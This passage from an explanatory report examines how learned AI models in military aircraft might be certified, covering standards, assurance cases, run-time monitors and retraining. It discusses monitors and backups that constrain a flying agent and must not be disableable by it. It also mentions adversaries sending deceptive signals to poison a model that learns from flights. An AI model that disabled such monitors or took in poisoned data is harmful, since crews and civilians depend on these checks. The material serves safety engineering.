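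**An agent that commands flight.** An agent that commands flight can also fail catastrophically, by flying the aircraft into the ground. If nothing can intervene in time, it belongs in category 1 and its index is 1. A safety trip moves it to category 2, but in the catastrophic column the index is still 1. Engineers could argue for category 3, and so an index of 2, if every command has to pass a monitor backed by several independent safeguards.

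A monitor therefore reduces the formal requirements on the agent by at most one step here, even if it provides nearly all of the aircraft's protection. The monitor itself needs the most thorough checking, because an accident follows if it fails when the agent is wrong.

The standard dates from May 2012. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of Pentagon slides, DeLuca and Vega (2024) report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Pentagon issued Change 1 in September 2023 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm. That purpose is another reason to count a misidentified airliner as a hazard. A new edition, 882F, depended on a recommendation from the group and approval from a standards council. A GlobalSpec catalogue entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the active, current version, and there is no public sign that 882F has replaced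 it.

### Where tracing breaks down

Completing the tasks for index 1 would give engineers little information about a learned agent, because the agent can fly badly even when its code has no faults.

The same difficulty arises with DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software, which military programmes also use. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for them, and trace every link in both directions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) describes the aim as ensuring that every line of code serves a requirement and that the code meets every requirement.

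A trained network breaks this chain because engineers cannot show which weights implement a requirement or whether a particular weight is unnecessary.

Structural coverage, the usual check on tracing, also loses its value. Engineers record which parts of the code their tests execute. In hand-written software, a line that never runs may have no requirement behind it, or the tests may be incomplete. In a simple network, one test executes every multiplication. Each unit that calculates max(0, x) has two possible outcomes, but in a layer of hundreds of units, one input will usually produce both outcomes across the layer. A single test can therefore give complete statement and decision coverage of a network whose behaviour is almost entirely untested.

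Traceability can also be lost after training, when a compiler turns the network into instructions for a particular chip. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) explains that TVM, an existing machine-learning compiler, makes so many transformations that tracing them is difficult. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wrote a simpler compiler that produces a separate output at each step, so an engineer can check one step at a time. They used it to run LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on simulators of the chip. This approach can show that the aircraft runs the network the developers trained, but not that the network is suitable for its task.

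Less critical software avoids much of the problem, because Level D does not require structural coverage or tracing down to the code. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some learned software, including a classifier for runway signs, can be compatible with conventional methods up to Level C. They write that standard verification is not enough above that level.

A civil assurance level can be misleading for a military model. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose a Level D process for Air Sight, which distinguishes military from civilian vehicles in images from a surveillance aircraft. Level D is reasonable if the only concern is the safety of that aircraft, because a classification error does not affect how it flies. But Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the output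 may influence tactical decisions. If a crew attacks a bus because the model classified it as military, the severity under *MIL-STD-882E* is catastrophic.

Their process also combines its results into a single score out of 100, and a high total can hide a serious weakness in one area. Suppose development, verification and quality assurance each score 95 and configuration management scores 55. With equal weights the total is 85, which counts as "strong assurance", even though the team may not know which version of the model is aboard. Requiring a minimum score in each area would prevent this.

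### Learning assurance

EASA's answer for civil aviation is to ask for evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished software. Its guidance sorts AI by the role of the human user, and EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, sets out the current scale:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
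| 1 | Assists a person with information or a decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under a person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

An identification model that advises a pilot would be at level 1, and an agent that flies while a safety pilot watches would probably be at level 2. The levels do not measure how severe a failure would be. A wrong identification from a level 1 model can contribute to more deaths than a faulty level 2 autothrottle, so the safety assessment has to establish severity separately.

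The process for producing the evidence is called learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, which makes a W:

1. Write requirements for the model and the data, including the conditions in which it will work.
2. Collect and label the data, and check that it represents those conditions.
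3. Train the model and verify it on data it has not seen.
4. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify that version too.
5. Have someone independently check the data and the learning process, then test against the original requirements.

Engineers also have to estimate how much worse the model may perform on new data and show that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. Because requirements cannot be traced to individual weights, these steps provide a record of why the model should behave as intended.

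In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and level 3 AI, and took comments until 12 August. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Developers of combat agents could already borrow ideas from Issue 03, but it is a draft of non-binding guidance.

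### A joint industry standard that is still a draft

Industry is writing its own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why existing standards could not be relied on for AI.

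EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. That month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The same page lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, including a gap analysis, for June 2027. The industry may therefore agree fairly soon on a process for identification models trained on labelled examples. For reinforcement learning agents like those on the X-62A, the committee will first have to identify what that process does not cover.

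Both efforts are civil. EU law generally keeps military aircraft outside EASA's remit, and the EU's AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions a partnership with the EDA and a technical cooperation agreement with NATO, but neither makes a standard binding. No military airworthiness authority appears to have publicly adopted EASA's AI guidance or ED-324 as a requirement. An authority could still accept either as part of a developer's evidence, as many do with DO-178C.

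### Assurance cases and enclosed models

When no standard fits, developers can present an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. For an agent that flies, the main claim might be that engaging it makes a crash into the ground no more likely than in normal flying. The case could divide this into smaller claims:

- the monitor detects every approach to the ground early enough
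- the backup manoeuvre works from every state the agent can reach
- no fault in the agent can disable the monitor or the backup
- the terrain map and sensors are accurate enough

A reviewer can attack each claim separately. The second is probably the weakest, since an agent may reach attitudes that no pilot has tested.

Sherifi describes a more general version that NASA and several companies worked on. It requires developers to argue that a system has three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specification describes the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the system does what the specification requires in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything else the system contains does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is the hardest to show for a trained network, because the same weights can produce both useful and unwanted behaviour.

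An assurance case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe and missed the danger. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in response. Reviewers of a learned agent's assurance case need enough time, expertise and independence to look for flaws in it.

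The case for certification is easier to make if the model is enclosed in something that engineers can verify. Christensen and colleagues propose safety nets that use a stored list to correct a network's errors. They argue that these nets meet several of EASA's objectives on verification and generalisation "by construction", whatever the network's design. A poor network needs a longer list, which takes up more memory but does not make the combined system less correct.

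This is the developers' own reading of the objectives, not a certificate from EASA. Their two test systems are also much smaller than the real collision-avoidance systems, whose tables have about 30 to 20,000 times as many entries per part. A dogfighting agent has no table of right answers to match, so the closest equivalent is run-time assurance, which bounds the aircraft's motion instead of the network's answers. Sherifi likewise recommends pairing learned software with a backup that engineers can approve under existing standards.

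### Military rules for testing AI

Military authorities have written rules specifically for AI, but these mostly concern how organisations manage and test it. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101 on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to programmes that the Pentagon's test director oversees. A 2025 guidebook on testing during development is advisory, and neither document replaces an airworthiness finding.

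Directive 3000.09 has a stricter rule for weapon systems. If a system's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, it must be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features. The revision President Trump ordered in June 2026 could change this rule.

Pressure for speed also comes from inside the Pentagon. Its January 2026 AI strategy treats slow testing and certification as obstacles to fielding AI, and lets officials waive requirements not set by law. Airworthiness rules are largely military regulations, so in principle officials could relax many of them without Congress.

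Britain's main document is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published Part 1, the binding directive, in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to manage its ethical and safety risks throughout its life. It does not set an acceptable error rate for a combat identification model or a minimum number of test flights for an agent. An aircraft with AI aboard still needs its ordinary approvals under the Military Aviation Authority's rules.

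The EDA's 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, recommends ways for European countries to develop and assess military AI, but national authorities decide whether to adopt them.

| Document | Status in 2026 | Binding on military aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, Change 1 | Appears to be in force | Yes, where a US contract requires it |
| Manual 5000.101 | Issued December 2024 | For US programmes under the test director's oversight |
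| JSP 936, Part 1 | Issued November 2024 | Yes, within UK defence |
| EDA white paper | Issued 2025 | No |
| EASA guidance, Issue 03 | Proposed, consultation closed | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | No |

### Which evidence survives retraining

All these processes are easiest to apply to a model that does not change. Sridhar and colleagues exclude models that learn in operation, but still found that Air Sight had no structured process for updates after approval. It would need one, because their monitoring showed that the system encountered vehicles and conditions that its training data did not represent.

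Lockheed Martin retrained the Overwatch model between flights. Much of the evidence about an aircraft can survive such a change, provided that engineers replace only the weights and leave the network's structure, inputs and connections alone:

| Evidence | After the weights change |
|---|---|
| The model has no data path to the weapons | Still applies |
| The monitor and backup keep the aircraft within a limit | Still applies if their assumptions about the aircraft and the commands still hold |
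| The model finishes its calculation on time | Usually still applies, because a simple network does the same number of multiplications |
| The compiler translates networks correctly | Still applies, but engineers must check the new file |
| Bounds on the network's outputs, or a safety net's list of corrections | Engineers must recalculate them |
| Accuracy on recorded signals | Engineers must repeat the tests |
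| Pilots notice the model's mistakes | Doubtful, because the new model may make different ones |

Separation inside the aircraft, as on the Gripen E, makes the first rows easier to establish, but the lower rows depend on what the model has learned.

### The case for rapid updates

Keeping an old model in service can also be dangerous. In a hypothetical example, an enemy radar starts using a new mode that the current model always misidentifies. In one week, crews encounter the new mode 200 times, along with 10,000 emitters that are not hostile. A retrained model identifies the new mode correctly 95 percent of the time, but its false-alarm rate on the other emitters is 0.1 percent, up from 0.05 percent. With the retrained model, crews would get 190 more correct warnings that week and five more false "hostile" labels.

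Whether to install the update depends on how many aircraft would be lost to missed warnings and how many of the false labels would lead to a shot. The update may save lives in a war against a capable air force, but five more false labels could be unacceptable on a patrol among airliners. Ordinary approval processes do not count the lives that may be lost in such a war while the update waits months for verification.

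Air forces have also long made similar updates, regularly loading new mission data files without approving the whole aircraft again. DO-178C provides for separate approval of data files that change how software behaves. One condition is that engineers can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. A set of weights is technically a data file, but it rarely meets this condition, because new weights may change the output for every emitter.

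### The case for repeating verification

This is the best reason to test the whole model after every update. An enemy who knows that a model learns from each flight could also transmit deceptive signals, hoping the software will record and mislabel them.

The tool that labels new signals therefore needs checking as well. EASA's paper for aviation authorities proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. By this test, the Overwatch labelling tool would need qualification unless analysts check its labels before training, which would reduce the time the tool saves.

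Repeating the tests for an identification model can be quick. In the earlier base-rate example, the false-alarm rate had to be about one in 2,000. If a model raises no false alarms on about 6,000 independent recordings of non-hostile emitters, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below that. A computer could run this test in minutes, but collecting and labelling recordings that represent the next mission is slow.

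Frequent updates, though, raise the chance that a model will pass this test by luck. A model with a false-alarm rate of exactly one in 2,000 has about a 5 percent chance of doing so. If a squadron tests 20 such models, one after each sortie, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Keeping that chance near 5 percent for the whole series would require each update to pass about 12,000 recordings without a false alarm. Reusing the same recordings raises the risk further, because developers gradually learn what passes.

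### Approving the update process

An authority could approve a bounded update process in advance instead of approving each model. The approval would fix the network's structure, its inputs and outputs, its connections, and the conditions of use. It would also list the permitted sources of training data and the tests that every new version must pass. These tests would include a separate limit on false alarms for each important type of emitter, so that improvement on one type could not hide a decline on another. A named person would sign for each version. If a version failed, the aircraft would keep the previous one.

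No military authority appears to have publicly described such an approval for a learned model on a crewed fighter. Such an approval is a realistic goal for identification, because engineers can test each new version by replaying recorded signals. They would still need to withdraw the approval if the recordings stopped resembling the signals crews encounter, and to brief pilots on what had changed.

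Evaluating a new version is much harder for an agent that flies the aircraft, because each version chooses its own path and so creates the situations it then has to handle. Flights recorded with one version cannot show what another would have done next. An authority could approve updates to an agent on the condition that a fixed, independently verified monitor enforces every state limit. That approval could cover the risks of flying into the ground or leaving a test area, but not how well the agent fights or whether a pilot used to the previous version would recognise a mistake in the new one. Those would need new trials in a simulator and in the air.
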